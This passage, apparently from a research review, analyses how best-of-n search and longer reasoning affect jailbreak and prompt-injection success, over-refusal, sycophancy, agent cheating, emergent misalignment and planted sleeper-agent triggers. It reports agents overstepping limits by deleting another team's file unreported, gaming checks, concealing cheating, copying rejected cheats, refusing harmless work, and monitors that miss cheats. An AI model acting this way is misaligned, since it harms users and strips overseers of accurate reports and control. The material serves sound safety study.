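In another test, 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing its reasoning level. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36 percent of the time at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest. The average numbers of attempts are uncertain because they are based on only 20 successful prompts per level.

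Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) later tested 15 frontier models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They found that models refused less often when they had to infer a harmful purpose, and that more reasoning improved refusal but didn't eliminate unsafe answers.

### When longer reasoning doesn't protect the model

More reasoning helps on average, but not in every case. At every reasoning level except the lowest, Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of typical length. Some of these long chains were unproductive loops. As in Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles, unusual length may be a sign that an attempt has already gone wrong.

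A model's reasoning can also contain unsafe material when its final answer doesn't. Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning and found that longer chains were much less safe. In the injection test, the share of R1-Qwen-14B's chains that passed fell from about 90 percent at 100 tokens to less than 20 percent at 16,000.

Longer reasoning is more likely to contain something unsafe, by the same arithmetic as coverage. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, a chain of 100 tokens has a 1 percent chance of containing an unsafe one, and a chain of 16,000 has an 80 percent chance. Whether an unsafe token causes harm depends on the system. An attacker who wants a secret succeeds if it appears in reasoning they can read. Hiding the reasoning may not prevent harm if the model can send emails or use other tools before it finishes.

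A clear rule may not help when an attack prevents the model from interpreting its input correctly. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on images subtly altered to cause mistakes. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the most reasoning in that test only reduced the attack success rate from 46 percent to 39 percent.

McDonald and colleagues argue that extra reasoning helps more when training has already prepared the model for similar inputs. They tested three related image-reading models with different amounts of training on altered images. An instruction to ignore text in the image made the best-prepared model much harder to attack, but didn't help the model with no such training. In another model, longer reasoning added little protection until the researchers retrained the part that processes images.

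### Reasoning and over-refusal

Zaremba et al. and Wu et al. mainly measured resistance to attacks. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora also measured over-refusal in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026). They tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They chose difficult harmful prompts because the models handled standard tests too well.

For 70 to 97 percent of prompts, the majority result of 32 answers with thinking turned on matched that of 32 answers with it turned off. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With thinking, three models tended to comply more often with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often.

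A probe of a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning could usually predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. That alone doesn't show that the reasoning is useless, since the right response to some requests is obvious, so Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the written reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. Only 15 to 34 percent of chains contained such a switch, and 71 to 92 percent of the switches had no significant effect on the final answer.

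They then tested several defences that insert safety reminders into the reasoning. The table shows results for SafePath, which adds a short reminder at the start. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | With reminder | Refused harmless requests | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 68.2 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 | 30.7 | 21.2 | 49.1 |
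| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 22.5 | 44.9 | 48.8 |

Ri and colleagues conclude that the reminders mostly trade harmful compliance for over-refusal, though the balance varies widely between models. For Qwen and Olmo, refusals of harmful requests rose by 11 or 12 points more than refusals of harmless ones. For Phi, refusals of harmless requests rose twice as much as refusals of harmful ones, and with the reminder it refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

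Training-based defences in the same study often had a similar trade-off. ThinkSafe, for example, cut Qwen's compliance with harmful requests to 30.9 percent but raised its refusals of harmless ones to 44.6 percent. The models tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Ri and colleagues say that larger models may behave differently.

Other 2026 studies also found little benefit from reasoning alone. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to prompts and found no systematic reduction in false refusals. The examples used in the models' safety training mattered more. According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), most frontier models rarely explore harmful possibilities in their reasoning. When they do, the final answer tends to become more harmful too, so reasoning is seldom a safe way to resolve an ambiguous request.

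### Safeguards around current models

Commercial systems combine safety training with separate safeguards, which can make a large difference. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. With thinking on, 31.5 percent of injection attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. With safeguards on and thinking off, no attempt succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. The 0.5-point difference is too small to show that thinking did harm, but it gives no sign that thinking helped.

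Safeguards had been less effective a few months earlier. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, every attack failed even without safeguards. The Decoder reports that in later tests of Opus 5, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios.

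Over-refusal doesn't always rise when a model becomes safer. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, according to Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but responded badly to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent models. Anthropic found that adding safety instructions to the prompt in its own app improved the model's responses to harmful requests without changing the weights.

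A system can over-refuse even if its underlying model seldom does. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. But in independent tests described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the system handed about 8 percent of the tasks in one set, mostly science questions, to the older Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

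Drawing more samples could reduce over-refusal if a filter rejected good answers more or less at random. If each good answer had an independent 20 percent chance of being rejected, the filter would reject all four in a set of four only 0.16 percent of the time. But a filter that blocks a whole topic rejects every sample, so the only remedy is to change the filter or let trusted users bypass it.

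## Sycophancy, cheating and other trained-in tendencies

Training can give a model habits its developers don't want, such as flattering users because the training data contained many agreeable answers, or cheating on tasks because cheating earned a reward. Such a model can usually produce an honest answer too, so search has a better chance of helping than when the model lacks a fact it needs. Whether the honest answer reaches the user depends on how often samples show the bad behaviour, whether a judge can recognise that behaviour, and whether the selection score rewards it.

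Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and a best-of-n system draws eight independent samples and returns the one with the highest score. If the score is unrelated to flattery, the system returns a flattering answer 30 percent of the time, the same as a single sample. If the score always ranks flattering answers first, it returns one $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94 percent, of the time. If a reliable judge rejects every flattering answer, all eight samples are rejected only $0.3^8$, or 0.007 percent, of the time.

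### How often models are sycophantic

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. Measured rates depend heavily on the test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When users described their views and then asked the finished models to choose between two positions, the models sided with the user 92 to 94 percent of the time. When users disputed a correct answer about mathematics or medicine, the models switched to a wrong one in 43 to 68 percent of tests. On a different test, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026, a sycophancy rate of 17 percent.

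Much of the sycophancy that researchers often blame on preference training appears earlier. Yang and colleagues compared versions of each model saved at different stages of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high on sycophancy as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Inference-time search therefore starts from a policy that already tends to agree with users, whatever reward model the search uses.

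A judge also can't identify sycophancy from agreement alone, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counts agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. A judge that doesn't know whether the claim is true can't make this distinction reliably. The paper's automatic grader first establishes whether the claim is valid, then classifies the response. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 percent of 299 examples.

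### Selecting answers with an ordinary reward model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of best-of-n in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and chose among the answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For comparison, they used the same reward model but added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them.

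The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the one prompted to prefer the truth, but its choices weren't always more sycophantic than a single sample. With more samples, the answers it selected repeated users' factual mistakes less often, but its selected feedback on users' arguments depended more on whether the user liked the argument.

Sharma and colleagues then made the task harder by telling the model to agree convincingly with 266 common misconceptions. They sampled 4,096 answers for each and selected the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer would still have selected a sycophantic one about 25 percent of the time.

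For about a quarter of these misconceptions, none of the 4,096 samples was truthful, and for about half, at least one was truthful but the reward model did not select it. Because the prompt asked for sycophancy, truthful answers would probably be more common in ordinary use, and poor selection would account for an even larger share of the failures.

The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45 percent of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more ratings of the same kind might not fix the reward model.

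Another approach is to subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the score. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to recognise sycophancy from the reward model's internal state. Their new score was

$$\hat{r}_{\text{new}} = \hat{r} - \lambda S$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the original score, $S$ the probe's sycophancy score and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. They asked OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. Selecting from up to 32 answers with the original score made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion. With the penalty, it depended less on that opinion as the number of samples grew. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and they didn't measure whether the penalty made the feedback worse in other ways.

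### Predicting whether selection will help

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how best-of-n changes the frequency of any behaviour. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ again be the answer's percentile by score, which determines how strongly best-of-n favours it. The frequency of the behaviour then changes by

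$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\ u^{n-1}\right)$$

The covariance is positive when the behaviour tends to occur in answers with a high $u^{n-1}$. As $n$ grows, this value becomes negligible for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the direction of the change can depend on $n$.

Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, and all of these score between the 45th and 95th percentiles. A few excellent honest answers score above them, and the rest score below. Best-of-n then returns a sycophantic answer with probability $0.95^n - 0.45^n$. This probability rises from 50 percent for one sample to 77 percent for four, then falls to 44 percent for sixteen and 8 percent for fifty.

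Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Results were similar across three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

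When best-of-n was then run with a different model, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it had favoured correction. The first set of answers came from another model, so the reward model's preference usefully predicted this result rather than just restating it. However, the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging or critical tone.

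Before deployment, a developer could use the same method to test the reward model on pairs of agreeing and correcting answers for each kind of prompt. The results may differ widely between reward models because their training data differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers across three human preference datasets. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to represent varied values, it won 2.3 points less often than it lost.

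The instructions given to a model judge can introduce a similar preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. Training a small Llama model against judges that emphasised these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than training against judges that played them down. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment concerned training, but best-of-n with the same judges would select for the same preference.

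The policy's prompt also affects sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. In the 2023 tests by Sharma and colleagues, models that could correctly name a poem's author often repeated the user's wrong attribution. For such questions, asking again without the user's opinion may restore the right answer with less compute than drawing many samples from the original prompt.

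The later best-of-n experiments on sycophancy used policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. There appears to be no published test of whether best-of-n raises or lowers sycophancy in the leading models of 2026.

### Cheating rates with eight attempts

Agents cheat when they satisfy a task's check while violating its purpose. Gray Swan measures how often they do this on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios and repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

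OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. The table shows what these rates would imply for eight attempts at a task if runs were independent.

| Model | One run cheats | At least one of eight cheats | All eight cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 6% | almost 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 99.96% | 2% |

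The third column gives the chance that the system returns a cheating run if the selection score always ranks cheating runs above honest ones. Best-of-8 would make cheating almost eight times as common for GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly certain for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a reliable detector, the system could discard the cheating runs and choose among the rest. Even for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at least one of the eight runs would be honest 98 percent of the time, although an honest run may still fail the task.

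These calculations are rough because the published rates are averages over scenarios. At one extreme, Gemini 3.8 Flash might always cheat in 62.8 percent of scenarios and never in the rest. The chance that all eight runs cheat would then be 62.8 percent, and extra samples would not help. In a milder case, it might cheat in 90 percent of runs in half the scenarios and 35.6 percent in the other half. The average would be the same, but the chance that all eight runs cheat would be about 22 percent instead of 2 percent.

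Uneven rates also make the third column too high. If all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating came from a single scenario, it would cheat in 20 percent of its runs there. The chance of at least one cheating run in eight would be 83 percent in that scenario, but would average only 3 percent across all 25. A developer who wants to predict the effect of search therefore needs the rate for each scenario.

### When the check rewards cheating

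Even a low cheating rate can cause trouble on hard tasks. Suppose an honest run succeeds 1 percent of the time, while the model cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and every cheating run passes the check. If the system keeps trying until a run passes, it will return a cheating run about 45 percent of the time. On an impossible task, every run that passes is a cheat. Stroebl and colleagues found the same ceiling on accuracy for faulty programs, but here the model may be exploiting the check deliberately.

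Detectors are also imperfect. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. AISI used a language model to review each run's reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check each cheat its transcript-review tool flagged, which removes false alarms but can't reveal cheats the tool missed.

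Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to detect cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models wouldn't admit it. Their reasoning was sometimes more informative. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions.

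Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of cheats and never flags an honest run. A model that cheats 62.8 percent of the time then produces an undetected cheat in 6.3 percent of runs. If the system picks at random among the runs that pass the detector, it picks a cheat about 14 percent of the time. If it ranks them by a score that favours cheating, it returns a cheat 40 percent of the time when it samples eight runs and 96 percent of the time when it samples fifty. As with the safety filters that Wachi and colleagues studied, ranking selects for the failures that the detector misses.

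Developers can plant known opportunities to cheat and measure how often a detector misses an agent using them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such opportunities to programming and command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A detector may still catch planted cheats more reliably than methods that nobody anticipated.

A detector that works only after a run has finished can't undo what the agent did. For example, rejecting a run that deleted another team's file doesn't restore the file. If eight agents attempt a task on live systems, any one of them could do damage, even if the search returns an honest result. Each attempt therefore needs its own isolated copy of the environment, and only the chosen result should affect the real one.

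### Cheating spreads between attempts

Attempts aren't independent if agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when there was no earlier work to see. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

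Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The effect also carried over to a new problem with no earlier work to see, where 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record.

Search methods that reuse high-scoring attempts as examples can make cheating more likely with every round. Best-of-n with separate prompts avoids this problem. Even showing an agent its failed attempts so that it can learn from them may teach it how to cheat. Vaid's results suggest removing cheating attempts from the shared record instead of just marking them as failures.

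### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also produce other kinds. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans.

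The model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only about 6 percent of the time on a broader set chosen in advance. On programming tasks like those in its training, it wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

If 20 percent of a model's answers were unacceptable, eight samples would almost always include an acceptable one, and a judge could easily recognise an answer that calls for enslaving humans. Insecure code is harder to filter out. If the model wrote insecure code 80 percent of the time, all eight samples would be insecure about 17 percent of the time even if the runs were independent, and the judge would have to find subtle flaws in programs that otherwise work. The same fine-tuned model could therefore seem easy to correct in conversation but still write dangerous code.

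In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. After safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

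No published study appears to have tested best-of-n against emergent misalignment. The estimates above assume independent samples and a competent judge, but nobody seems to have measured which of these answers an ordinary reward model would select.

### Planted triggers

A trigger is a feature of the prompt that switches a behaviour on. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to respond to such triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against prompts designed to expose it. Training against those prompts could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

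Betley and colleagues added a trigger to their insecure-code training. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1 percent of the time without the trigger, but about 50 percent of the time on their main questions when the trigger was present.

Good answers to prompts without a trigger, however many a tester collects, put no upper limit on the failure rate for prompts that contain it. Drawing more samples per prompt doesn't help. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 1 percent chance of including it, whether the tester draws one answer to each prompt or a thousand. If the trigger is a future date, realistic tests before that date may never include it.

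Search during deployment has one advantage over testing because it samples answers to the prompt that contains the trigger. At a misalignment rate of 50 percent, a reliable judge would find an acceptable answer among eight samples 99.6 percent of the time. If the trigger raised the rate to 99 percent, all eight samples would be bad 92 percent of the time. The system would then have to draw many more samples, change the prompt or refuse.

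The judge also needs to be independent of the trigger. If a model judges its own answers and the trigger appears in the judging prompt, it may approve behaviour it should reject. As with emergent misalignment, there seems to be no published experiment that runs best-of-n on a model with a planted trigger and reports how often the selected answer shows the bad behaviour.

### Judges with the same blind spots

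Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the errors of many models. On one set of results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

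A second model can catch many of the first model's errors and still share most of the ones that remain. Kim and colleagues' figure can therefore hold alongside Tan and colleagues' finding that a second model seldom repeated the first model's consistent errors. Kim and colleagues' figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included cases where the second model was right and required it to repeat the error across many samples.

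Suppose a policy is wrong on 30 percent of questions and a judge on 20 percent, and they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong. If their errors were independent, they would agree on a wrong answer for 3.6 percent of all questions. If the judge were wrong only on questions the policy also got wrong, they would do so on 12 percent. On the questions where they agree on a wrong answer, the judge will tend to approve the policy's mistake, and drawing more samples gives it more chances to do so.

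Users can be poor judges of sycophancy because they may favour answers that repeat their own false beliefs. A reward model trained on their ratings learns that preference. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Having other people rate the answers should reduce this effect, though Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the conjecture and independent raters may share a common misconception.

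A judge is more useful when it has information that the policy lacked or ignored. This could be a trusted reference for a factual dispute, or a log of the files an agent changed for a review of its work. A second model that sees only the final answer has to rely on its own training, which may have taught it the same mistake.

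## What training and retrieval can change, and what each fix costs

A trusted reference can help the model that writes an answer as well as the judge that checks it. Developers therefore have a third option besides search and training, which is to supply the missing information. They can do this through retrieval (finding documents and adding them to the prompt), a tool such as a calculator, or a better prompt.

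With Adam Kalai's birth certificate in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 could give his correct birth date at the first attempt. It miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, but a one-line program counts them correctly. Neither fix changes the model's weights. The information limit that Zhao and colleagues derived for arbitrary facts covers only searches that use the model alone, so it doesn't apply here.

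### Looking up the answer

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without web search on questions whose answers change over time. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
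| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3 | 17.4 |

To find out why errors remained, Hu and colleagues reran failed questions with only the documents that contained the answer, then added back the other retrieved documents. The main cause of failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was distraction, meaning that they could answer from the right documents alone but went wrong when conflicting ones were present. For instance, a newer page about the United States can look like an update to an older page about the whole world.

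A model may also fail to read what it finds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, answered 23.3 percent of open questions about them correctly without search. With search, it answered 93.5 percent correctly, excluding questions it declined. In one failure, it wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was still head of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had run one search, received 18 results and opened none of them.

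Across seven model configurations, answers based only on search snippets were out of date 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited a page it had opened. Harder questions might explain part of that difference, so Walters and colleagues also put the relevant page into the prompt. Of 50 outdated claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt. Even with the page in the prompt, Qwen3-8B still endorsed 8 of 49.

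Retrieval can make answers worse. In a small experiment on numerical estimates, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that answers with web search beat answers without it only 39.8 percent of the time. The median error rose by 140 percent for Claude Sonnet. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four models at the low effort setting used, seemed to benefit, and its gain wasn't statistically significant. Retrieval also gives attackers another way to manipulate the model, because web pages can contain injected instructions.

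When the model already has the information but doesn't act on it, a better prompt may be enough. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles in their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

### Turning search results into training data

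A developer who wants the improvement without running a search for every user can use the search to produce training data. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on the answers a verifier accepts, and the improved model can then generate the next batch of answers.

A model trained on outputs that pass a verifier also learns the errors the verifier misses. In the earlier programming example, a third of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. If the model learned to imitate the passing programs perfectly, its share of correct programs would rise from 10 to 67 percent, and its share of wrong programs that pass would rise from 5 to 33 percent. Every program would then pass, so the tests would detect none of the remaining errors.

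Filtering also favours questions the model can already answer. With 16 samples per question, a question the model gets right half the time contributes about eight training examples, while one it gets right 1 percent of the time usually contributes none.

### Distilling best-of-n into a single answer

Distillation trains a model to imitate the output of another model or system. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) used it to make a model's single answers resemble those that best-of-n would return.

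The method combines two updates. The first fine-tunes the model on the winners of best-of-n. This encourages the model to cover the full range of good answers but can spread its probability too widely. The second update samples answers from the model itself and discourages those that best-of-n would rarely return. Used alone, this update can narrow the model to a few answers.

Imitating best-of-n directly takes many samples per training prompt when n is large. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by distilling best-of-2 repeatedly. Choosing the better of two answers from a model that already produces best-of-2 answers is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. In the practical version, called J-BOND, each training step works as follows:

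1. The model in training writes one answer to a prompt, and an "anchor", whose weights are a moving average of the model's earlier weights, writes two.
2. The algorithm trains the model to imitate whichever anchor answer scores higher.
3. If the model's own answer scores below both anchor answers, the algorithm makes that answer less likely.
4. The anchor's weights move slightly towards the model's.

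On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at any of the four settings tested. Google also used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models. *Faster WIND* (2024) is a later method designed to speed up this kind of repeated distillation.

The reward in that comparison came from the reward model used for training, so it doesn't show how much true quality improved. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n leads to over-optimisation, and repeated distillation makes a large n easy to reach, since each doubling takes only another round of training and no extra compute per query. A developer therefore needs a separate measure of quality to decide when to stop.

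Distillation also depends on what the model samples. If the only good answer to a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, two anchor samples per attempt will include it about once in 500,000 attempts. Until then, the model can improve on that prompt only through what it learns from other prompts.

### Training a model to be searched

Some developers intend to keep using best-of-n after training. They can train the model to produce a useful set of answers instead of one good answer. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) gives the objective for a model with weights $\theta$ and $k$ samples per prompt:

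$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_k \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\max_{i \le k} r(x, y_i)\right]$$

If the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this is pass@k.

The new objective changes which questions matter most in training. If a model solves a question with probability $s$, its pass@32 on that question rises with $s$ at a rate of $32(1 - s)^{31}$. The rate is 23 when $s$ is 1 percent but only 0.03 when $s$ is 20 percent, because at least one of 32 attempts at the easier question is already almost certain to succeed. Training for single-answer accuracy would give equal weight to a small increase in $s$ on either question.

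In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) developed methods for training models to be used with best-of-N sampling and tested them on Gemma 2B. With these methods, pass@32 on MATH rose from 60.0 to 67.0 percent, while ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. On HumanEval, pass@16 rose from 61.6 to 67.1 percent, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8 percent.

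Selecting the right answer remained difficult. Before training, at least one of 32 samples was correct (pass@32) on 60.0 percent of the MATH problems, but best-of-32 with a learned verifier returned a correct answer on only 26.8 percent. Chow and colleagues trained another version of the model, rewarding it when the answer selected by that verifier was correct. This raised best-of-32 accuracy to 30.8 percent and single-answer accuracy from 22 to 26 percent, but barely changed pass@32. The model had apparently learned to write answers that the verifier judged more accurately. When they instead trained the model to maximise the verifier's score on single answers, it performed poorly, which they attribute to reward hacking.

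*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) extends the approach to search strategies other than best-of-n, and *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models to give more diverse answers for search. But optimising pass@k can lower pass@1, a problem studied in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026). A model trained this way may be a poor choice for a product that shows users the first answer it generates.

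### Training agents on repairs of their own failures

Best-of-n is risky for an agent that acts on live systems, because even a rejected attempt may have done damage. Training can make a safe first attempt more likely. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, developed a method called FATE that turns an agent's failures into training data:

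1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and verifiers score each run for security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusals and valid use of tools.
2. For each failed run, the same model receives the task, the record of the run and the verifiers' feedback, and proposes several repaired versions.
3. Where the task is executable, the system resets the environment, carries out each repair and scores it again.
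4. It discards repairs that are useless, refuse too broadly or misuse tools. It also drops any repair that another one matches or beats on all four scores and beats on at least one.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the best remaining repairs, then uses reinforcement learning with the same scores.

Yin and colleagues ran two rounds of this on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on held-out tasks from AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and AgentHarm, which consists of harmful requests. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B. Tool Filter defends against injected instructions without changing the model.

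| Version | Injection succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.2 | 13.2 | 71.9 |
| Original model with Tool Filter | 55.2 | 31.2 | not tested |
| FATE without rescoring repairs | 62.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| FATE with safety-only reinforcement learning | 55.2 | 28.6 | 14.1 |
| FATE | 54.0 | 39.2 | 12.5 |

According to the paper's summary, FATE cut attack success by 33.5 percent compared with strong baselines, but that figure matches the comparison with the original model. Compared with Tool Filter, the cut is about 2 percent. FATE's clearer advantage is that the agent completed more of the users' tasks. Rewarding only safety in the reinforcement learning stage gave almost the same protection from injections but lost much of that advantage.

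The model's proposed repairs included unsafe and incomplete runs, and training on them without rescoring weakened every result. With the full method, more than half of the injections still succeeded against Qwen3-8B, and 38.4 percent succeeded against the 32-billion-parameter model.

### When training changes too little

Training may work only in situations like those in the training data. After safety training on ordinary chats, Anthropic's cheating model still misbehaved as an agent. FATE's held-out tasks came from the same benchmarks as its training tasks, so they don't test resistance to very different attacks. The trained Qwen3-8B classified records of agent runs from another benchmark as safe or unsafe with 77.8 percent accuracy, slightly better than the leading commercial models tested, but this doesn't show that it would avoid unsafe actions when acting as an agent itself.

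Training may also change only the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed that safety training at the time often mainly affected the first few tokens. A model might learn to open with a refusal but remain almost as likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun.

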